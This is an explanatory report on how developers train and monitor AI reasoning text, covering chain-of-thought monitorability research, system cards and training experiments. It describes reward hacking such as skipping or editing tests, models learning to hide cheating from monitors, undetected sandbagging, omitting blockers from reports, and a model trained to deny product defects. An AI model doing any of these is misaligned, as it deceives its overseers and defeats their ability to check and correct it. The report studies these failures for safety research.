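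The helpfulness grader used to train DeepSeek's R1 learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, so its scores reflected a strong model's preferences rather than whether a weaker reader could verify the response. The questions in these pairs didn't require much reasoning. On maths and code, R1's reward depended on correctness, format and language. The helpfulness reward therefore didn't cover the problems where checking is hardest, though a clear style learned on general requests might carry over to a difficult proof.

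DeepSeek also found that the model could exploit its preference graders. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The company therefore used these graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. If a model can learn to raise its helpfulness score while its work gets worse, a high score is poor evidence that the work is easy to check.

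### Written rules about legible work

Some developers write down how they want a model to behave and use the document in training. A written rule can cover any kind of task, including tasks with no answer key, which the 2024 method can't handle.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give heavy weight to keeping its own work, and any models it helps to build, legible to humans. Anthropic also reasons that because Claude works so quickly and skilfully, it may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. This aim is very close to that of the 2024 experiment.

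According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce training examples and to rank possible responses. Responses that are easier to check could therefore rank higher, which would make this legibility training. But it is unknown how many of the examples involve legibility, or how much weight the legibility clause gets when it conflicts with another aim, such as brevity.

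Applying the rule also requires a person or model to judge whether a response is legible. A strong model may approve text that most people couldn't follow, and DeepSeek's proof verifier could do the same. A rule could require the judge to be a weaker model or a hurried person, but Anthropic has not documented such a test.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The February 2025 version says that showing the working can make an answer easier for the user to check and learn from. This advice covers only the visible answer, and it is milder than Anthropic's clause because it presents easier checking as a benefit of showing the work, not as a requirement. It is not known whether OpenAI rewards its models for following this advice during training.

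In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* that the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### What recent model documentation discloses

The documents released with new models contain more about whether developers can monitor private reasoning than about whether training makes anything readable. The training description in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about as general as GPT-5's and doesn't mention a reward for clear writing in either the reasoning or the answer.

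The card reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitor noticing. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a code.

A readability reward probably wouldn't fix Astra's omissions. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why an OpenAI monitor might fail. The relevant information may be missing from the chain of thought, or it may be in a form the monitor can't understand. Astra's problem is missing information, and clearer writing helps only when the information is there but hard to understand. Guan and colleagues also write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation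 pressure directly on chains of thought, which would rule out a strong reward like DeepSeek's.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

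OpenAI is more explicit about the quality of the work that users see. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertises professional-standard outputs and "cleaner code style". Cleaner code is usually easier to review, but the announcement doesn't explain what training produced it.

The same models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two of OpenAI's tests of whether a model mentions an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI considers the problem serious enough to give "blocker deception" its own page in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A report that leaves out the missing file can be easy to read, but the reader can't tell from it that the work was done without the file.

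In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's private reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The reason is unclear because, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *Behold Mythos!*, the company did not disclose its training data or methods. Denser reasoning doesn't necessarily conflict with the constitution's clause about legible work, since the model's answers and finished work could still be clear.

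Google DeepMind researchers have proposed that developers run the legibility and coverage tests before releasing a model. It is unknown whether the company rewards either property in training. Its public documentation is also sometimes out of date. The index in its *Model cards*, whose latest entry is dated 5 November 2026, includes Gemini 4 Argon but not Gemini 4 Carbon, which the company had released to selected users a week earlier.

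### Objectives by developer

The table below combines these findings with the press reports about OpenAI's universal verifier. An entry of "unknown" means the developer has not disclosed the practice but may still use it.

| Developer | Objective | Text it applies to | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | One consistent language | Chain of thought | Documented |
| DeepSeek | Helpfulness to the user | Final summary | Documented |
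| Anthropic | Work that people can follow | Claude's work in general | Documented as a rule in a text used for training; its weight is unknown |
| OpenAI | Working that users can check | Visible answer | Documented as guidance; any reward for it is unknown |
| OpenAI | Quality as rated by a "universal verifier" | Responses, including creative writing | Reported; whether it rewards clarity is unknown |
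| Google DeepMind | Legibility and coverage | Chain of thought | Documented as a measurement; any use in training is unknown |
| Microsoft | Human control over the model | The model's conduct | Documented as a draft not yet used in training |

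## Why developers avoid training the reasoning text itself

DeepSeek directly rewarded its model for how its chain of thought read. Since its first reasoning model, OpenAI has instead tried to keep optimisation pressure off the chain of thought and to read the text as evidence of what the model is doing. The main experimental support comes from March 2025, when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating. The model cheated less often but did not stop, and its cheating became harder to see. This is a strong argument against punishing bad thoughts but a weaker one against rewarding clear writing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the policy had not kept models easy to monitor.

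### Why untrained reasoning can serve as evidence

A model's answer is poor evidence of its intentions, because training rewards answers that look good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a reasoning model's chain of thought is better evidence, because reinforcement learning shapes it only by favouring text that leads to a well-rewarded answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a plan to misbehave. When a user asks an ordinary model to think aloud, the resulting text lacks this advantage, because training pushes it to look helpful, just as it does the rest of the output.

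The policy also depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, which they may have to do on hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes new text, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, mostly in ordinary language because they learned from human text.

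Korbak and colleagues trust monitoring more when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task than when it does so only by habit, which it might lose or override. But that need arises only for acts that take a lot of reasoning, and some harmful acts may take very little. Even on a hard task, the text may include only the innocent part of the reasoning. Finding a plan to cheat is therefore much stronger evidence of misbehavior than finding nothing is of good behavior.

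### What a monitor caught by reading the reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested the idea on OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, which was still in training and came from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model worked as an agent, editing files and using tools to add features to a program until all the tests passed. The researchers were looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Two hacks spread to nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made it skip tests.

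The monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt and no special training. One version received only the agent's actions and final output, while the other also received its reasoning. The researchers could easily find instances of both hacks afterwards with a text search, so they could calculate how many each version had caught.

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Alarms that were right |
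|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and output | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates how well both versions performed, because it counts alarms about any other misbehaviour as false. The catch rates cover only two simple hacks that the researchers already knew about. They had come across few others that the monitor missed, but had not searched systematically.

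GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it was monitoring, and the still weaker GPT-4o-mini also caught some of the hacking. So a weak reader could follow a strong model's text, as the prover–verifier game had intended, without any legibility training. But noticing a stated plan to cheat, as the monitor did, is easier than finding a subtle error in a solution, as the game's verifier had to, and a model that makes an honest mistake has no plan to state. People therefore still need solutions they can check, even when the reasoning is monitored.

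### What happened when the monitor joined the reward

Baker and colleagues then tried to use a monitor to train a less advanced model not to cheat. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the edits. This measured cheating independently of the monitor, which read only the model's reasoning in this experiment.

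The baseline model earned reward just for passing the tests. It cheated more and more, but openly, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. A second model earned reward for passing the tests without setting off the monitor. Early in training, it produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. Later it cheated less than the baseline, but still at a substantial rate. The monitor missed nearly all of this cheating, so a developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

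The monitor did better when the researchers used it only to screen finished work. They let each model try a problem up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Midway through training, the baseline model often used up all its attempts because its reasoning revealed its cheating, but little of that cheating got past the monitor. For the model trained against the monitor, undetected cheating began to rise about a quarter of the way into training.

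Developers usually can't measure cheating directly in every task. If they could, they could stop the training before this point and keep the early benefit. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the reasoning unrestricted and accepting a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model or a higher running cost. Like the legibility tax, this trades performance for oversight, but the loss comes from leaving the text alone.

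The experiment involved only simple cheats, and complex ones may be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. Baker and colleagues also used a fixed monitor, whereas the verifier in the 2024 game was retrained each round on the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers. Retraining a monitor in this way would require labelled examples of concealed cheating, which a developer would struggle to collect.

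Google has since reported a similar result in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The company analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same, which makes it more likely that the pressure caused the increase.

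### Penalties for bad content and rewards for clarity

The 2024 legibility paper had already warned that pressure on a chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions. With the later evidence, the argument goes as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward.
2. If only the outcome counts, the model loses nothing by admitting in its reasoning that it is cheating, so the admission can stay there.
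3. If the reward also falls when the reasoning reveals cheating, the model can raise it again either by behaving better or by revealing less.
4. The grader can't tell these apart, so training may strengthen either.
5. Unless the developer can measure behaviour in some other way, innocent-looking reasoning no longer shows that the model is behaving well.

A reward for clarity risks teaching a model to hide misbehavior only if the grader gives lower scores to reasoning that admits it. DeepSeek's language reward only measures the share of words in the target language, so a model doesn't raise its score by leaving out a plan to rewrite the tests.

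Rewarding a broader judgement of quality is riskier, because a language model that rates how clear and sensible a chain of thought is may mark down an admission of cheating along with the muddle around it. The clarity reward would then include a penalty of the kind Baker and colleagues tested. The verifier in the 2024 game comes even closer to such a penalty, because it scored how convincing a solution was, and a solution that admits to a fudge isn't convincing. Applying that form of legibility training to private reasoning would probably lead to the problem its inventors had warned about.

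Rewarding clarity might also do harm even if it doesn't penalise admissions. A model that learns to write its reasoning for a reader may write an explanation instead of working notes, and leave out more of the work that determines its answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that training reasoning to be shorter, to follow a certain style or to use valid steps might make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. They cite Baker and colleagues' experiment in support, but it tested a penalty for bad content, not a reward for style.

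Baker and colleagues are themselves more open to training the reasoning text. They suggest that a measure of legibility, such as one from prover–verifier games, could be added to training to improve monitorability. They also mention supervising only part of the chain of thought.

Leaving the text alone carries risks too. Reinforcement learning for correctness can make reasoning less like ordinary language, as DeepSeek saw with R1-Zero. But earlier research had found that correctness-only training can also make reasoning more monitorable in the early stages of training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested this across several model families and found that the gain was not universal and depended strongly on the training data.

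The case against mild clarity rewards is therefore mostly precautionary. The precaution is sensible for a company that relies on reading the reasoning text, because concealment is hard to detect and a clear answer after private reasoning gives users much of what they want. The case doesn't show that every reward on reasoning must backfire, and Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that involves no monitor.

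### Pressure without a direct reward

A developer that never grades the reasoning still puts some pressure on it, and not only by training the answer. If people see the reasoning, or a summary of it, when they choose between responses, their preferences can feed back into training. OpenAI also used its monitor to find and fix flaws in its training environments. Baker and colleagues point out that this removes the hacks the monitor can detect and leaves any it misses, although they had found no evidence of harm from it.

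Developers also have commercial reasons to train the reasoning text. A company that shows reasoning to users will want it to comply with its content rules. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, but it gives a monitor less to read. Baker and colleagues suggest that a separate model could write summaries for users, so the company could apply its content rules without training the original text. They see no similarly easy way to cut costs or improve capability while leaving that text alone.

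### What researchers asked developers to disclose

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025. Its authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as the UK AI Security Institute and several research groups, all writing as individuals. Pachocki was among them, and Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman endorsed it. They asked frontier developers to do three things:

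- develop standard evaluations of monitorability
- publish the results, methods and limitations in the documentation for each model
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model

One proposed measurement is to have another model rate how readable the reasoning is. Researchers could also test how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, or alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. The most direct approach is to let a model misbehave in a test environment and record how often a monitor catches it.

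The paper doesn't call for a ban on training the reasoning. It suggests that a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training. But if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable, the paper says a developer could reasonably accept the loss. It also doesn't recommend showing the reasoning to users. Doing so might help outsiders spot problems, but it would add to the pressure to make the reasoning look safe.

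The requests have gained some institutional support. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that companies develop and publish such evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to file the requested information with the European AI Office. Davies and Bearman, who found that no company covered their full set of indicators, want developers to give third parties access to chains of thought. They also want figures on how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the reasoning adds to detection.

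### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI announced its own set of tests on 18 December 2025 in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. It contains 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, sort them into three types:

- Intervention: the researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question. If the model's answers change, the monitor should find signs in its reasoning that the hint influenced it.
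- Process: the researchers choose a problem with few possible routes to the answer, such as a maths problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. If the model gets it right, the monitor should be able to find the route.
- Outcome property: the researchers set a task whose result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor should notice.

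The main metric combines two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the behaviour in question, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

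This metric allows fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad cases and 99% of good ones scores 0.98 however common the bad cases are. Its F1 score, a more familiar measure that combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, would be 0.99 if half the cases were bad and about 0.66 if only 1% were. A developer using F1 could therefore mistake an improvement in a model's behaviour for a loss of monitorability.

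The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so it includes legibility in a practical sense. Odd wording lowers the score only if it stops the monitor from finding the information it needs.

Guan and colleagues found most frontier models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. A monitor given only the reasoning did much better than one given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and a weak monitor did better when it could reason for longer. Asking a model follow-up questions also improved monitoring. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale OpenAI had then reached.

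The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation overall, which is a practical form of the monitorability tax. In a separate March 2026 study, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

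Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with Astra scoring significantly lower than Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of Astra evading its monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. It also presents Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. This result is less reassuring if the flags relied on reading the models' reasoning, because a less monitorable model would then draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

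A few days after the release, Pachocki gave three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything down. He called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He hopes to combine it with monitors that have access to a model's internal activity.

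OpenAI's study of 10 November supports part of this account. It traces the trend to better pretraining, some architectural changes, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the result from December 2025, but that result concerned how well monitors performed, while the November study measured how much control models have over what they write. A model could gain more control over its reasoning without yet using that control to conceal anything.

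None of these four causes requires anyone to reward or penalise the chain of thought, so a developer could follow the policy perfectly and still lose monitorability as its models improve. Better pretraining is an especially awkward cause because it is also one of the main ways to make models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) collected evidence that base models with lower perplexity (better text prediction) go on to do more without written reasoning. The researcher asks every frontier developer to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done.

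The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), that its tests of models before release showed several of the properties that make them monitorable weakening. Some of the change may have gone unmeasured. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

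### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. This design runs text through some of the same layers several times before the model writes the next word. The model can then do more reasoning without putting it into words, which weakens the argument that hard tasks force it to write its reasoning down. As of early December 2026, Astra's use of the design had been reported but not documented.

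Pachocki replied that he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models. His main technical point, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, is that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can't do an unlimited amount of reasoning between words. But a factor of two still allows a real increase, and OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes have an effect.

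The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that the loops are the cause. According to 华尔街见闻's translation, he thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He points out that Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, needs 80% more text than Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. He accepts that monitorability fell but sees no evidence that the architecture caused it.

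His explanation accounts for the shorter reasoning better than for the decline. Astra scored lower than Sol at most output lengths, so brevity can't be the whole cause. This doesn't show that recurrent depth is the cause, because Astra was also trained differently from Sol. To find out, researchers would need to train two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, and compare how well monitors read their reasoning.

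Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, because others might go further even if OpenAI did not. A policy of leaving reasoning untrained would not stop them, since it restricts only what a company rewards, and a company could still build a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

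### When developers train the reasoning by accident

Companies have also broken the policy by accident. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed in its documentation that it exposed reasoning text to training rewards. Such exposure weakens the assumption that the model had no incentive to make its reasoning look good, but it doesn't by itself show that the model learned to conceal anything. That depends on how often the exposure happened and whether the rewards changed with what the reasoning contained.

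OpenAI has had similar accidents and investigated the consequences. It found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy of trying not to grade reasoning and began work on better internal safeguards. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

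These findings are compatible with Baker and colleagues' experiment, in which concealment appeared only after a good deal of training against the monitor. A small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning may have little effect, but developers don't know how much is safe, and readers can't tell from the text whether a grader has already influenced it. A company that wants outsiders to treat a model's reasoning as evidence therefore has to show which graders had access to it during training, not just state that it aims to leave the text alone.

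## Training reasoning to be informative without training against a monitor

Leaving the chain of thought untrained has not kept models easy to monitor, so some researchers are looking for a safer way to train it. They reward a model when its reasoning makes its output predictable, instead of penalising bad thoughts. Bakker and Anwar, with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, used this reward to restore part of the monitorability that three models had lost. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models that had lost none. But a model can still learn to conceal things even when the reward doesn't include a monitor, and some of the improvement probably comes from longer reasoning.

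### Measuring how much reasoning reveals

The method relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outputs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose a coding model is equally likely to write an honest solution or a cheat, so an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After reading the model's reasoning, the observer puts the odds at 90 to 10. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provided about 0.53 bits of information.

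Mutual information is the average of this reduction over all the chains of thought the model might write. Bakker and Anwar count only the information about the output that the reasoning adds beyond the prompt. If the prompt already makes the output certain, the reasoning adds none and the mutual information is zero.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that reading the reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy only if the reasoning carries some information about the output. They also proved that carrying some information isn't enough, since the reasoning might reveal a program's variable names but not whether the program cheats. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, an earlier version of the approach, also states that the monitor must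 be able to extract the information.

### How the training works

For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought z and an output o. The training procedure then calculates how probable each output would have been after every chain of thought in the group. Attempt i earns:

reward = (1 ÷ length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here p is the probability the model itself assigns. The first term measures how likely the output is after the reasoning that led to it, and the second measures how likely it is, on average, after the group's reasoning.

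In the coding example, suppose half the chains of thought make cheating 90% likely and the other half make it 10% likely. If we ignore length, an output that follows its reasoning earns log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.85, and one that goes against it earns log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or −2.32. Nine in ten outputs follow their reasoning, so the average is 0.53, which matches the earlier calculation.

The model gets the same reward for openly planning to cheat and then cheating as it does for planning honest work and then doing it. It gets a lower reward when it writes an honest-sounding plan and then cheats. A penalty on bad thoughts creates the opposite incentive.

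Bakker and Anwar took this reward from Anwar and colleagues and made two changes. They cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by improving reasoning that is already among the most informative. They also limit how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought can drift from those of the starting model:

maximise the capped reward, subject to drift ≤ ε

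They measure drift with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each output's probability. If a chain of thought used to lead to cheating half the time, the divergence is 0.04 when it now does so 60% of the time and 0.64 when it does so 90% of the time. Most of the experiments set the drift budget, ε, between 0.4 and 1, and training automatically tightens or relaxes the limit to stay near it.

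The limit is meant to discourage private codes. Without it, a model could make its output predictable by cheating whenever it wrote some innocent phrase. The model can still change which chains of thought it writes, so monitorability can improve in two ways. The model may behave as before but write its plan openly ("revelation"), or it may switch to different reasoning and different behaviour ("replacement").

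### Restoring lost monitorability

Two of the three damaged models had learned to hide misbehaviour. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers had rewarded for passing visible tests on short Python problems while evading a monitor. It often cheated by writing code that passed those tests but failed the full set.

The other was GPT-OSS-120B, playing a customer-support agent for a fictional company. The researchers trained it on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects and then described a monitor looking for such concealment. The training applied no reward to its reasoning, but the model still learned to obscure its plans. It typically reasoned that no public advisory existed and answered "no", although internal records confirmed the defect.

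| Measure | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false alarms on other solutions | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support: known defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the coding test, undetected cheating fell from 85% of all solutions to about 17%, mainly because the model cheated less. To find out why, Bakker and Anwar gave the retrained model's reasoning to the original model. The original model solved 48% of the problems with this reasoning, compared with 12% with its own. The training had therefore mostly moved the model towards reasoning that already led the original model to correct code. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

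Without the drift limit in the coding test, the model cheated on only 11% of problems but solved just 21%, and the monitor raised false alarms on 20% of the solutions that didn't cheat. Without the limit in the support test, the model stopped denying defects altogether. With it, denials fell to 14% after 500 training steps but averaged 25% after 700, with large differences between runs.

For the third model, Bakker and Anwar trained GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. This cut the median length of its reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 881 tokens (word fragments) to 261. They combined Emmons and colleagues' grades for legibility and coverage into a monitorability score out of 4, which fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Recovery training raised the score to 3.66 while preserving 80% of the reduction in length.

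This recovered 56% of the loss, but the researchers' own data suggest that less compression would have done about as well. They also saved the model after 100 of the 200 compression steps:

| Test | After 100 compression steps | After 200 steps and recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.62 at 367 tokens | 3.66 at 384 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test | 3.91 at 115 tokens | 3.91 at 119 tokens |
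| AIME | 3.73 at 1,583 tokens | 3.69 at 1,637 tokens |

Recovery training did better when it started from the 100-step model, at least on GPQA Diamond, where it recovered 59% of the loss and kept 77% of the saving. On AIME it recovered only 12% of the loss and kept 61% of the saving. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the scoring. The model that scored 3.66 on GPQA Diamond scored only 3.47 on the same questions in a separate comparison in the paper.

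### The effect on accuracy

Retraining GPT-OSS-120B caused little or no loss of accuracy. The table shows the results with the looser drift limit, ε = 1.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, retrained | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Compressed | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, retrained | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

So there was almost no legibility tax in the sense of lost accuracy, but the reasoning took more computation. The original model's median reasoning on GPQA Diamond grew by 44%, to 1,269 tokens, while its monitorability score, already close to the maximum, rose by only 0.05.

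### Predicting unsafe responses

Bakker and Anwar also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded, on three benchmarks of harmful requests. They cut off its chains of thought at the end of each sentence, let the model continue from there and labelled each response safe or unsafe. They then tried to predict the label from the partial reasoning, using two language models and an activation probe, a simple classifier trained on the DeepSeek model's internal activity.

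The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe responses that a monitor predicts correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Unsafe responses | GPT-4.1-nano monitor | Qwen3.5-35B monitor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
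| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The SORRY-Bench result is the most informative, because the monitors improved there although the model's behaviour hardly changed. Even so, the better text monitor's balanced accuracy stayed below 75% on every benchmark. The probe remained ahead of the text monitors, which may mean that the text still leaves out some of what the network contains. But the probe, unlike the text monitors, also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

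### Longer reasoning and repeated answers

The reward is divided by the length of the output but not by the length of the reasoning, so it doesn't discourage wordy reasoning. On a test of ethical judgements, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning grew from an average of 33 sentences to 61 after 50 training steps, and to 109 after 100. Bakker and Anwar chose to report the 50-step model after seeing this growth.

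They also tested whether the added text mattered by checking which passages changed the probability of the model's final answer. The share of chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 15% to 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of passages that had this effect fell from 7.3% to 4.3%, so a reader had to read more text to find the important parts.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, so length alone may explain part of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain everything, because the frequency of influential passages in the compressed model rose from 26% to between 31% and 33% after retraining. A useful control would be to train a model only to write more and then compare how well monitors predict its behaviour. Bakker and Anwar leave open whether their gains are compatible with concise reasoning.

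A model could also earn the reward by stating its answer in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues give three reasons why this may not be a serious problem:

- Language models tend to reason step by step.
- The model may not have settled on an answer while it is still reasoning.
- Repeating an answer earns little if the other attempts' reasoning predicts the same answer.

The last point is weaker on questions where the attempts disagree, because naming the answer at the end of the reasoning would earn most of the available reward.

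To test whether a model would exploit the reward, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that revealed how the reward worked. With an ordinary prompt, 4% of the model's chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55% when the prompt explained that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, and to 26% when it described the estimator in detail. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and they concluded that current models do not seem to exploit the reward.

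The copying figures are less reassuring than that conclusion. The prompt that led to the most copying also produced the highest estimate of mutual information and the lowest coverage score, 3.52 compared with 3.81 for the ordinary prompt. A repeated answer helps an observer predict the output but doesn't explain it. The ten support examples in Bakker and Anwar's paper are better. After retraining, the reasoning states the answer every time, but it also cites the internal record that supports it.

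### Whether leaving out the monitor removes the danger

In a December 2026 summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar write that the objective needs no labels or monitor and so avoids "training against the monitor". This is true of the reward, and it removes the most direct incentive to hide. A mutual-information reward would generally lower the model's score if its reasoning and behaviour increasingly diverged, as they did in the Google training run that Cheng highlighted.

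But concealment can arise even when training judges only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may begin to write safe-looking reasoning too. And if safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, training reinforces both. Anwar and colleagues saw reasoning become misleading in maths and formalisation tasks when they rewarded only task success. The model wrote what looked like genuine working, then gave an answer that exploited a flaw in the grading.

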